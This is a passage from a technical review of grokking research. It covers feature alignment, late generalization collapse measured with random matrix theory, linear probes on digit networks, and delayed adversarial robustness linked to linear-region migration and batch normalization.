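alignment = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ × ‖y‖²)

where y is the list of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. If y is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then Ky = λy, and the alignment is simply λ/‖K‖. Moving down the list of eigenvectors therefore lowers the alignment while the inputs and the output scale stay the same. Kumar and colleagues attribute the shift from prompt to late generalization, and then to none, to this falling alignment.

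Late generalization requires a training set of intermediate size. To learn a quadratic function of D inputs, a kernel method with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples, while a network that changes its features can learn it from on the order of D. For 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100. With a few thousand examples, a network can't generalize while its features stay fixed, but it can once they change. Kumar and colleagues also found that poorer initial alignment in their quadratic task lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn better features.

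They did this with random inputs, not digits. One could build such labels for MNIST images, but they would no longer identify the digit shown, so only the images would be natural. Still, the method suggests why a network needs enlarged weights to grok digits. If the initial features already fit the true labels fairly well, a network with standard weights is unlikely to generalize late. Large weights would then be one way to produce a delay and poorly fitting labels another, although on Kumar and colleagues' account the network must also change its features slowly at first.

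### What happens after ten million steps

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, kept the usual three-layer network and 1,000 digits but trained for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the images. They used α = 8 and no weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about 1 million. It then fell to about 50%, a late drop they call anti-grokking, while training accuracy stayed essentially perfect.

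A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the fall: test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed near that peak. The weight norm fell or levelled off in this run but kept rising in the one without weight decay. As in Zhou and colleagues' digit run, the network generalized late without weight decay, but weight decay helped it keep generalizing.

The fall in test performance also makes it unclear whether this run counts as grokking. Carvalho and colleagues require test performance to stay high for much longer than it took to rise. Here it rose for roughly 900,000 steps and began to decline soon afterwards, so the run arguably doesn't meet their definition. A run of 100,000 steps would have missed most of the improvement and all of the decline.

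Prakash and Martin present the late fall as a new phase of grokking, but Fan and colleagues mention a broadly similar earlier result. Lyu and colleagues had trained a type of linear network whose test accuracy reached 100% and then dropped to nearly 50%, which they called misgrokking.

### Detecting the fall from the weights

Prakash and Martin wanted to detect the fall without using any training or test data. For a layer with weight matrix W, which has N rows and M columns, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N. Large eigenvalues belong to the input patterns that the layer amplifies most. In a trained network, the number of eigenvalues near a large value λ often falls off roughly as

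density ∝ λ^(−k)

Eigenvalues ten times as large are 10,000 times as rare if the tail exponent k is 4, but only 100 times as rare if k is 2. According to the theory Prakash and Martin use, k is above 5 or 6 in a nearly random layer and close to 2 in an ideally trained one, and a value below 2 indicates overfitting.

On digits, the exponent averaged over the two hidden layers was 4.0 before the network generalized, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after test accuracy fell. The decline fits the theory, but accuracy peaked well before the average reached the supposedly ideal value of 2. Prakash and Martin attribute the mismatch to the small training set.

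In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), they made a second measure their main signal. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps their sizes. Random matrix theory says that the eigenvalues of such a matrix should then stay below about

σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

where σ is the standard deviation of the entries. For a layer with 200 rows and 200 columns, the limit is 4σ². An eigenvalue far above the limit is a correlation trap.

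The name "correlation trap" is misleading, because shuffling the weights removes correlations. A trap comes from an unusual set of weight sizes, which shuffling preserves, and a single huge weight can be enough to produce one. At α = 8, the first-layer weights start with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If that stayed roughly the same, one weight larger than about 7 in magnitude would produce a trap, and Prakash and Martin found one of −14.8 after the fall. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant doesn't change the number of traps, so the count isn't just another measure of the weight norm.

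Without weight decay, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps after accuracy fell, and the second layer had one. With weight decay, the first layer had two and the second had one, although accuracy barely fell. The second paper reports no traps at peak accuracy, but a table in the first paper lists one per layer for the run without weight decay. The number of traps is therefore only loosely related to how far accuracy falls, and it is unclear how much warning it gives.

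Golechha's measures did worse. Activation sparsity dipped slightly at peak accuracy but otherwise kept rising, as it had before the network generalized. Weight entropy fell sharply during the decline, as Golechha had seen it do during generalization. Circuit complexity stayed low throughout the decline. Anyone with test data could watch test accuracy instead, so the spectral measures are mainly useful for models whose data are unavailable.

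The network may have come to rely on particular training images. The input pattern that its first layer amplified most looked like noise before generalization, a smooth ring at the peak and an 8 after the fall. The optimizer could also be involved, because AdamW magnifies tiny gradients late in training. Repeating the run with plain gradient descent would help test this.

### The same fall in modular addition

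Prakash and Martin also extended the training of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy fell late in training too. They repeated the digit run at α = 4 as well, and the two experiments gave these averages for each phase:

| Experiment | Measure | Before generalizing | Near the peak | After the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, α = 4 | Test accuracy | 49% | 89% | 62% |
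| | Tail exponent | 6.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| | Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Modular addition | Test accuracy | 40% | 97% | 68% |
| | Tail exponent | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| | Traps per layer | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Test accuracy stayed far above chance in both experiments, although the abstract of the second paper describes it as collapsing back to chance. Training accuracy averaged only 73% in the first phase on digits, so that phase also includes the time when the network was still fitting its training images.

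Traps accompanied the late fall in test accuracy in both tasks, but the tail exponent fell on digits and rose in modular addition. The rise brought it almost back to its value before generalization, so it could not be used to distinguish a network that had lost its solution from one that hadn't found it yet. Prakash and Martin interpret the drop in accuracy on digits as overfitting to particular examples and the drop in modular addition as forgetting. If they are right, different internal changes caused the late decline in each task.

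A third paper, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports a similar decline in a GPT-2-style transformer that combines pairs of artificial facts. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some traps are harmless. To tell which ones matter, they feed random inputs through the network and measure how much its outputs change when they remove a trap. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but this is weak evidence that those models are overfitted, since some traps are harmless.

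## Whether the network learns better features during the delay on digits

A late rise in test accuracy could come from better internal features, or from a last layer that makes better use of features the network already had. Chou and colleagues measured these separately. In modular addition and two similar tasks, features improved gradually, starting well before test accuracy rose. On digits, features got worse before the rise, and they concluded that this case of grokking is spurious.

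### Separating the representation from the readout

Chou and colleagues split a network at its last layer:

scores = W × φ(x)

The representation φ(x) is the list of activations that enter the last layer for an input x, and the readout W is that layer's weight matrix. In the digit network, φ(x) contains 200 activations, which W turns into ten scores.

They use a linear probe to judge the representation by itself. They freeze everything below the last layer and train a new readout from scratch on the same training examples. If the probe does much better than the network on new examples, the features were good enough and the old readout was the problem. If both do equally badly, the features are probably poor.

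Suppose a tiny network has two activations, u and v, and calls an image a seven if 0.1u + v is positive and a one otherwise. In the training images, v happens to have the right sign, but in new images it often doesn't. The table gives (u, v) for the sevens, and the ones have the same values with the signs reversed:

| | Training sevens | New sevens | Network on new images | Probe on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
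| Good features | (3, 1) and (3, 2) | (3, 1) and (3, −2) | 50% | 100% |
| Poor features | (0.3, 1) and (0.3, 2) | (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −2) | 50% | 50% |

Both networks classify every training image correctly. With good features, a probe that favors small weights ends up near 3u + v, which classifies every new image correctly. With poor features, it ends up near 0.3u + v, so the misleading v still determines the answer.

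A probe can do well even if only a narrow range of readouts would work. The second measure, the critical dimension, captures how easily the classes can be separated in general. If p(n) is the probability that a straight boundary can still separate the classes after a random projection of the N activations onto n dimensions, then

critical dimension = sum of (1 − p(n)) for n = 1 to N

This is roughly the number of dimensions at which separation succeeds half the time, so lower is better. If two classes are centered at −2 and 2 on a line, each with a spread of 1 along it, the best readout is right 97.7% of the time, however far the classes spread sideways. A readout tilted by 45 degrees is also right 97.7% of the time if the sideways spread is 0.1, but only 58% of the time if it is 10.

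The third measure is kernel-label alignment. For every pair of inputs, Chou and colleagues compute the similarity φ(x) · φ(x′) and check how well these similarities match a table with 1 for pairs in the same class and 0 for the rest. In an idealized case, high alignment means a new readout would start to reduce the loss quickly. If alignment is higher on training examples than on test examples, updates to the readout favor the training examples.

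### Gradual improvement in addition, permutations and parity

The three rule-based tasks were addition modulo 113, combining two rearrangements of five objects, and parity, which here meant finding the product of three unknown entries in a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1. For each task, Chou and colleagues trained a small fully connected network and a transformer, with three random seeds each. They marked the onset of grokking as the point when test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum. For parity, they used 60% accuracy instead, because guessing is right half the time.

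The critical dimension fell throughout training. Between 20 and 80% of its total fall on training data came before the onset, as did 5 to 50% of its fall on test data. On a strict reading of Kumar and colleagues' account, features stay nearly fixed until a late switch, so the critical dimension should have stayed flat until the onset.

This is good evidence against an abrupt switch in most of these runs, but the test figures are less decisive. A late switch would have looked much the same where only 5% of the fall came before the onset. Part of the early fall happened while the networks were still fitting their training examples, before any delay began. Only one of the three parity transformers clearly grokked, but the averages include all three.

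Alignment was higher on training data than on test data. The gap was typically largest between fitting and the onset, then shrank. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout adapts to the training examples before the features are general enough. The gap was much smaller in comparison networks that didn't grok, but nearly all of those also had more training data. The addition transformer had the same amount in both versions, but its comparison run lowered the output scale s from 2 to 0.3, which also raised the learning rate nearly sevenfold and so made weight decay act faster.

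The two kinds of network reorganized their features differently. In both, the activations for each class became more compact. But as training went on, the average activations of different classes pointed in more similar directions in the fully connected networks and in less similar directions in the transformers. Two networks can therefore grok the same addition task with different internal changes. If a digit network's features change differently from those in one of these networks, that doesn't by itself show that it is undergoing a different phenomenon.

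Chou and colleagues also tested whether the features were useful for related tasks. They froze the networks trained on addition and trained probes to subtract. Late in training, the networks that had grokked gave better features for subtraction than those that had learned without a delay. They found the same for a variant of the permutation task.

### The evidence against the digit run

For digits, Chou and colleagues trained Liu and colleagues' three-layer network with α = 6 on 1,000 images for 200,000 epochs. Before test accuracy rose late in training, probe accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the features were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which they interpret as overfitting by the readout. With α = 1 and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared.

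The damage to the features must come from training, not from enlarging the weights. In a ReLU network without bias terms, enlarging the weights makes every representation longer but doesn't change its direction, so the critical dimension starts at its usual value. At α = 6, the starting scores are 216 times their usual size, and the changes that cancel them on the training images may have nothing to do with the shapes of digits.

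The evidence that the readout was the problem is weaker. Chou and colleagues trained each probe for only 200 steps, so it may not have fully fitted the training images. That would narrow the gap between its training and test accuracy even if it did no better than the network on new images. They list a probe that clearly outperforms the network as a separate warning sign, but they don't report it for digits. Poor features were therefore probably the main problem before test accuracy rose.

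In the earlier grid of digit runs by Liu and colleagues, slowing the last layer made memorization more likely, which also counts against a fast readout as the main cause of the delay. Slower weight decay in that layer could explain the result, so a fast readout may still have played a smaller role.

Chou and colleagues did find a probe that outperformed the network in a different experiment. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, some deliberately mislabeled. Test accuracy rose, fell and then partly recovered, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. As accuracy fell, the critical dimension rose. During the recovery, the features of the training images matched the wrong labels better than the correct ones. When they used no wrong labels, accuracy did not fall and the warning signs did not appear. Only the labels differed between the two cases, so the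 cause is much clearer than in the comparison on digits.

### Problems with the comparisons

Chou and colleagues support their conclusion by noting that the digit network ended at about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, "can easily achieve near 98% on the same task". They don't state how many images the support vector machine was trained on, but 98% is typical of training on all 60,000. With only 1,000, it would probably score in the low nineties.

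*Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) reports that a fully connected network with batch normalization and added noise, two common aids to training, reached 94.3% with 1,000 labeled digits and 99.2% with all of them. The network's developers used 10,000 more labeled images to choose its settings, so 94.3% slightly overstates what 1,000 labels alone can achieve. Against this benchmark, the digit network falls short by about 14 percentage points instead of 18, which still suggests that the recipe limits learning.

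But a test accuracy of 80% is also low for a digit network that groks. Lee and colleagues' ordinary run ended at 89.8% with a similar set-up. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, report 88% after 100,000 steps for a four-layer network with α = 8. Chou and colleagues tested on only 1,000 images, but the resulting standard error of about 1.3 points is too small to explain the difference.

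Their weight decay may be part of the reason. They set it to 0.0002, but Liu and colleagues found the inverse law on digits only for weight decays between about 0.1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by 18% over the run's million steps, and the delay formula gives a delay of about 9 million steps. Digit networks have generalized late without any weight decay, so the network could still improve in other ways. But its final accuracy is a poor guide to what the recipe can achieve.

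The control run lowered α from 6 to 1, used ten times as many images and trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200,000, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. More data may have been enough to remove the delay, since Fan and colleagues' four-layer network generalized without a clear delay on 7,000 images even at α = 8. Training with α = 6 on 10,000 images and with α = 1 on 1,000 images would separate the effects of α and dataset size.

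It is also unclear exactly when the features were getting worse. The usual onset rule can't apply to digits, because 5% of a final accuracy of 80% is 4%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Chou and colleagues give no other rule for digits. They also don't report repeated digit runs with different seeds, though they do for the other tasks.

### What happens to the features during the late rise

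Chou and colleagues describe how the probe and the critical dimension changed before the late rise in test accuracy on digits, but not how they changed during it. The network's last layer is a linear readout, so the features must have supported its final accuracy of about 80% by the end of training. If they had already supported that accuracy before the rise, a good probe should have clearly outperformed the network at that point. The probe did not, which suggests that the features improved as test accuracy rose.

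Fan and colleagues directly observed the features improving. They trained probes on every layer of their 12-layer digit network with α = 8. For all three training set sizes they show, probe accuracy rose in every layer whenever test accuracy rose. The late rise in test accuracy clearly involved more than a change in the last layer, although their network was much deeper than the usual one.

Sakamoto and Sato tracked how tightly the representations of each digit cluster. Their measure is

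spread = average of ‖φ(x) − class mean‖² / B²

where B is the length of the longest representation. Dividing by B² means that shrinking every representation equally leaves the spread unchanged. In their four-layer digit network, the spread among training images fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network fitted those images. This held for every weight decay they tried, averaged over five seeds, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen sooner.

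The spread would also fall if all ten digits collapsed onto a single point, which would ruin the features. Such a collapse is very unlikely, because Sakamoto and Sato found that a second measure, based on how evenly the class means are arranged, improved at the same time.

They also examined new images directly, comparing pairs of digits. While the network was overfitted, the average new image of a digit had already moved towards the correct side of the boundary, but individual images were so scattered that many fell on the wrong side. By step 100,000 they were much more tightly grouped. The late improvement therefore came at least partly from less scatter around a distinction the network had already begun to make. This resembles the explanation suggested earlier for film reviews, in which a large random part of the output hides a useful signal.

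Sakamoto and Sato prove that less scatter lowers an upper limit on the error rate. For each wrong digit, the limit includes a term

1 / (1 + m²/V)

where m is how far the class mean lies on the correct side of the boundary and V is the spread among all possible images of the true digit. With m² = 9V, each term is 10%, and the nine wrong digits together give a limit of 90%. Cutting V to a tenth brings the total down to about 10%. The limit is loose, so it explains why accuracy should improve but doesn't predict how much.

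They also prove that fitting takes time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the spread shrinks over a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay. This is the familiar inverse law, but for a change in the features instead of the weight norm. The proof assumes plain gradient descent and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't strictly cover their ReLU network trained with AdamW.

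Together, these results suggest that features on digits first get worse and later get better. No one has shown both stages in the same run, and the networks differed in depth, α and weight decay.

### Whether the digit run is spurious

Grokking is usually defined by the learning curve alone, so the digit run qualifies whether or not its features improve. By this definition, even a model that learns no features can grok, as Levi and colleagues' linear model does. Other papers, such as *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026), study the same effect, and Sakamoto and Sato include such work in their survey of grokking.

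Chou and colleagues effectively add a requirement that features improve throughout the delay, which is reasonable for someone using grokking to study how networks discover general rules. Before the onset, the critical dimension rose in the digit run and fell in the arithmetic runs, which is good evidence that they differ internally during that period. But calling the digit run spurious suggests that its late improvement isn't real, which is unlikely given the later changes in the features.

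An unusual training setup also doesn't show whether the network learns better features during the delay. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers deliberately induce clean cases of grokking, including by restricting the training data, as they did in their arithmetic runs.

A more useful test would compare the final features with the random ones the network started with. If a probe did no better on the final features than on the random ones, the late rise would only be a recovery from damage done early in training. If it did much better, the network would have learned something new about digits.

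One could also compare the grokked network with a standard network trained on the same 1,000 images. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared delayed and ordinary training in this way on two tasks. Both kinds of training produced the same features, but some of the ordinarily trained models encoded them more efficiently and could be compressed 25-fold, five times as much as the models that had grokked.

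## Image classifiers that become robust long after they become accurate

Most of the delays described so far depended on enlarged starting weights. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) argues that ordinary image classifiers grok too, without any change to the starting weights. In its experiments, accuracy on ordinary test images rises early, as usual, but accuracy on test images altered to make the network fail rises late. The paper calls this late rise delayed robustness.

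### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to see. To make an adversarial image, an attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and brightens or darkens each pixel, whichever raises the loss.

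*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes a version with a single step:

altered image = x + ε × sign(g)

Here x is the original image, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is how much each pixel gets brighter or darker. These small changes add up. Suppose a digit classifier's score for the correct answer changes by 0.1 per unit of change in each of the 784 pixels. With ε = 0.03, or 3% of the range from black to white, the attack lowers that score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 2.4. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that a network had 99.2% accuracy on ordinary digits but only 6.4% under a one-step attack with ε = 0.3.

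Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to that limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

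*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. Robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after the attack.

The usual defense is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 45.8% after a 20-step attack with a radius of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in a simple setting, making a classifier robust can lower its ordinary accuracy. There was little reason to expect that longer ordinary training would produce robustness.

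### The runs on images and text

Humayun and colleagues asked whether a network that doesn't grok on its test set might still grok on some other set of examples. They attacked the test images with PGD throughout training, using six radii from 0.03 to 0.20, and recorded the accuracy. They report delayed robustness in all of these runs:

| Data | Network | Timing given in the text |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | Fully connected, 4 layers of 200 units | Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 of 100,000 steps |
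| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, narrow version | Began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched test accuracy by 200,000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Convolutional network, 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | Late in training |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18, standard version | Late in training |
| Shakespeare text | GPT, 12 layers | Late in training |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Imagenette contains ten easily recognized classes from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. All the networks used the Adam optimizer, without batch normalization, a standard component of image classifiers. Weight decay was 0.01 on MNIST and zero on the other datasets.

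The most striking result is the ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training almost closed the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network still had a gap of more than 40 percentage points. Humayun and colleagues plot their accuracies but don't state them in the text. The gap could be small without high robustness, because a narrow network without batch normalization may have only modest ordinary accuracy. PGD may also have missed some image changes that would fool the network. If the loss is nearly flat around an image, the gradient gives the attack little information, so it is important to test such networks with stronger attacks.

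The attack was also weaker than the radii suggest. PGD took 100 steps on MNIST but only ten steps of 0.0156 each on the other datasets. If it started from the original image, those ten steps could move a pixel by at most 0.156, so it never reached the limits of 0.16 and 0.20. This doesn't affect the results at the smaller radii.

The delay may be less extreme when measured in passes through the data rather than in steps. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200,000 steps amount to 256 passes with batches of 64 images and 2,048 passes with batches of 512, the smallest and largest batch sizes the researchers compared. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 often lasts around 200 passes, so with small batches much of the rise in robustness could occur within a run of normal length.

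The Shakespeare network predicts the next character of a text. A letter can't be changed slightly, so Humayun and colleagues attacked the list of numbers that represents each character inside the network. The network therefore becomes robust, late in training, to changes that no one could make by typing. *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) also reports grokking in next-character prediction.

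When Humayun and colleagues made the MNIST network's starting weights eight times larger, ordinary test accuracy and robust accuracy both rose late in the same run. With standard starting weights, only robust accuracy rose late.

Whether this second case is grokking depends on the definition. *Grokking Happens All the Time and Here is Why*, the conference listing under the paper's earlier title, identifies adversarial robustness as the property that emerges late. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, a review of related work by Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), defines grokking as the unexpected appearance of "some desired property" well after the training error has approached zero. Delayed robustness meets that definition, but so would almost any other late improvement. The attacked images also differ from the fixed test set used in modular arithmetic, because the attack alters them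 in new ways as the network changes.

### How a ReLU network divides its input space

To explain the late rise, Humayun and colleagues look at where a network's units switch on and off. A ReLU unit switches where its weighted sum crosses zero. A network with one input and two hidden units shows the effect:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

Below 0 both units are off and the output is flat. Between 0 and 1 the output rises with slope 1, and above 1 it falls with slope −1. The two units' boundaries at 0 and 1 divide the line into three regions, and the function is a straight line within each.

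With 784 pixels, each first-layer unit has a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, that cuts the whole input space in two. Boundaries from deeper layers bend where they cross those of earlier layers. Together they divide the space into a huge number of flat-sided linear regions. Inside any one of them, the network's scores are exactly

f(x) = Ax + b

where the matrix A and the list b are constant throughout the region. A contains the slopes, meaning how much each score changes with each pixel. Crossing a boundary usually switches a single unit and so changes A.

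Counting the regions near an image exactly is impractical in a large network. Humayun and colleagues instead count the boundaries that pass close to it, and call the result local complexity:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, usually 25.
2. From the image x, move a distance r forwards and backwards along each direction. This gives 2P points, usually 50, around x. The distance r is usually 0.005.
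3. At each point, compute the weighted sum of every unit in the first layer, before ReLU. If a unit's sum is positive at some points and negative at others, its boundary passes between them, so count that unit.
4. Pass all the points through the first layer, and repeat the count for the next layer with the resulting activations. Continue through the network.
5. Add up the counts for all layers, and average the total over many images.

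Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 0.002 at x and changes by 0.6 per unit of distance along one of the directions. At the two points on that line, the sum is 0.002 ± 0.003, or 0.005 and −0.001, so the unit counts because the signs differ. If the sum changed by only 0.3 per unit of distance, the values would be 0.0035 and 0.0005, and the unit would not count unless its sum changed sign along another direction.

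The computation uses no labels or loss, so it works equally well on training images, test images and random points. It is approximate because each layer stretches the group of points. Humayun and colleagues found little of this distortion for r up to 0.014 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They also compared the method with SplineCam, which computes the regions exactly on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. The two measures followed a similar pattern at 20 stages of training on MNIST.

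### The fall, rise and second fall of local complexity

In most runs, local complexity first falls from its random starting value, then rises around the data, generally until the network has fitted its training images. Much later it falls again. The first fall did not occur when the researchers enlarged the starting weights on MNIST.

The late fall in local complexity puzzled Humayun and colleagues at first because it occurred around random points as well as around the images, so the boundaries between regions had to be moving somewhere else. Slices computed with SplineCam showed these boundaries gathering along the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. In the MNIST run with enlarged weights, two squares near the decision boundary contained about 123,000 and 88,000 regions at step 95,381, while two squares of the same size farther away contained about 33,000 and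 32,000. Humayun and colleagues call this movement region migration.

Balestriero and colleagues show the same change in an MNIST network trained for about 37 times as long as it took to fit its training images. The slice then contained half as many regions, nearly all of them close to the decision boundary. The slopes around the training images had also become small.

On MNIST with standard weights, robustness began to rise and local complexity began its late fall at about the same time, near step 10,000. Humayun and colleagues report that the fall always came before the late improvement in accuracy or robustness. In the Shakespeare run, the fall began before ordinary test accuracy had peaked. This timing makes local complexity a useful early sign of the late improvement, but it doesn't show that the moving boundaries cause the robustness.

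Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, independently found that complexity fell late in training as robustness rose. They trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and used a related measure of complexity, the average density of boundaries when a little random noise is added to the biases (the constants added to each unit's sum). Their starting weights were twice the size given by He initialization, which already gives weights about 2.4 times as large as PyTorch's default. This replication therefore supports the link between complexity and robustness, but not the claim that delayed robustness occurs with standard starting weights.

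### Why few boundaries need not mean robustness

Local complexity counts the boundaries between linear regions but doesn't measure the slopes inside them. A large region protects an image only if those slopes are small or the image is far enough from the decision boundary. The idea that larger linear regions make networks robust can therefore be consistent with *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which attributes the success of simple attacks to networks being too linear. In the digit example above, the score responded linearly to every pixel, which made the attack easy.

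Patel and Montúfar prove a partial link between the two quantities. Leaving out small correction terms, their result has the form

average slope ≤ constant × C × local complexity

where C is the largest factor by which any later part of the network can magnify a change. If C stays the same, a large enough fall in complexity forces the slopes down. But C can grow during training, in which case complexity can fall without making the network any flatter. They acknowledge that the bound may not fully explain how the two quantities move together.

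An attack can also move an image far beyond the neighborhood in which the method counts boundaries. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.03 moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.84, about 170 times the usual r of 0.005. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, the distance is about 1.7, or more than 300 times r. Humayun and colleagues found similar curves with larger neighborhoods, which is reassuring, although their shallowest MNIST network showed the late fall only in the larger ones.

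### What brings the effect forward or delays it

Humayun and colleagues varied the training and the network and summarized the effect on delayed robustness:

| Change | Data and network | Late robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 64 to 512 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Earlier |
| Depth from 2 to 6 layers | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Depth from 6 to 12 layers | Shakespeare, GPT | Earlier |
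| Width from 20 to 2,000 units | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| Width from 16 to 64 filters | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Earlier |
| Training set from 1,000 to 60,000 images | MNIST, fully connected | Earlier |
| The same increase, with random labels | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Weight decay from 0 to 1 | MNIST, fully connected | Later |
| Adding batch normalization | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and convolutional network | Absent or much later |

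They attribute the effect of larger batches to less noise in the gradients. But by any given step, a network trained with batches of 512 has also seen eight times as many images as one trained with batches of 64. Comparing the runs after the same number of passes through the data would show whether noise matters.

The effect of weight decay is less clear than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Humayun and colleagues write that weight decay can make region migration happen earlier or later, depending on the amount. In an appendix, they write that increasing it delays or removes the late fall in complexity around training images. On any of these accounts, delayed robustness differs from the late rise in ordinary accuracy that Liu and colleagues studied in digit classifiers with enlarged weights. They found that more weight decay consistently shortened that delay over a tenfold range.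 This difference is evidence that the two delays have different causes.

Depth also seems to have opposite effects. Deeper networks became robust earlier here, but Fan and colleagues' deeper networks generalized later. This contrast is weaker because their deeper networks also started with far larger scores.

The experiment with random labels is the most informative about what region migration means. When digits are labeled 0 to 9 at random, there is no rule to learn, and a network can fit the training set only by memorizing it. Humayun and colleagues found that with more of these images, local complexity rose for longer and the regions migrated later, but they still migrated. Region migration can therefore occur without generalization, so seeing it in an image classifier is not evidence that the network has learned a general rule like the one networks learn for modular addition.

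### How batch normalization interferes

Batch normalization adjusts each unit's weighted sum, z, according to the other images in the current batch. If μ is the average of z over the batch and σ its standard deviation, the unit receives

a × (z − μ)/σ + d

before ReLU, where a and d are a scale and a shift that the network learns. At the start, a is 1 and d is 0, so the unit switches where z = μ. Its boundary therefore passes through the middle of the batch.

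*Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) proves that this position brings the boundary as close to the batch as possible. If w stands for the unit's weights, the average squared distance from the batch to a boundary at z = c is

(σ² + (μ − c)²)/‖w‖²

which is smallest when c = μ. Batch normalization thus pulls boundaries towards the data at every step, while region migration requires them to move away. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that batch normalization and grokking "compete with each other".

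A network could in principle use the learned scale a and shift d to move boundaries away from its data. If d is three times a, the boundary lies three standard deviations from the middle of the batch, where it misses most images. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, extended the theory to include these learned values and measured trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Boundaries still cut through small neighborhoods of the data more often with batch normalization than without it, so the learned scale and shift did not cancel the pull toward the data in these networks.

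Humayun and colleagues added batch normalization after every convolution in their CIFAR-10 network, left everything else unchanged, and found no delayed robustness. Local complexity was higher than in the original run, didn't fall initially, and eventually declined less. In the text, they describe batch normalization as removing grokking, but in the summary table they allow that it may only delay it considerably, which a finite run can't rule out.

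Batch normalization may also reduce robustness for other reasons. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) cites an earlier finding by Galloway and colleagues that batch normalization makes networks less robust to attacks, even when it speeds up training and improves ordinary accuracy. The absence of delayed robustness fits the theory about boundaries but is not strong evidence for it on its own.

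### Whether deep networks "always" grok

The title's "always" is too strong. Humayun and colleagues write that modern, high-performing networks almost universally use batch normalization, but they left it out of every run in which they report delayed robustness on images. Their results show that the effect is common among image classifiers without batch normalization, but not that it occurs in the classifiers people normally train, and the comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that it usually doesn't. Transformers commonly use layer normalization instead, and Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that it did not prevent delayed robustness, so the objection applies less to them.

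The largest image experiment in the paper is a counterexample. Humayun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalization on the full ImageNet dataset, and local complexity around test images kept rising, with no sign of region migration. They describe the rise as indefinite, but a single run cannot establish that. Without a matching ImageNet run that omitted batch normalization, its effect is unclear. The dataset's size and variety may also have contributed, although more data made migration happen earlier on MNIST. Training the same network on ImageNet without batch normalization, for at least as many steps, would help separate these explanations.

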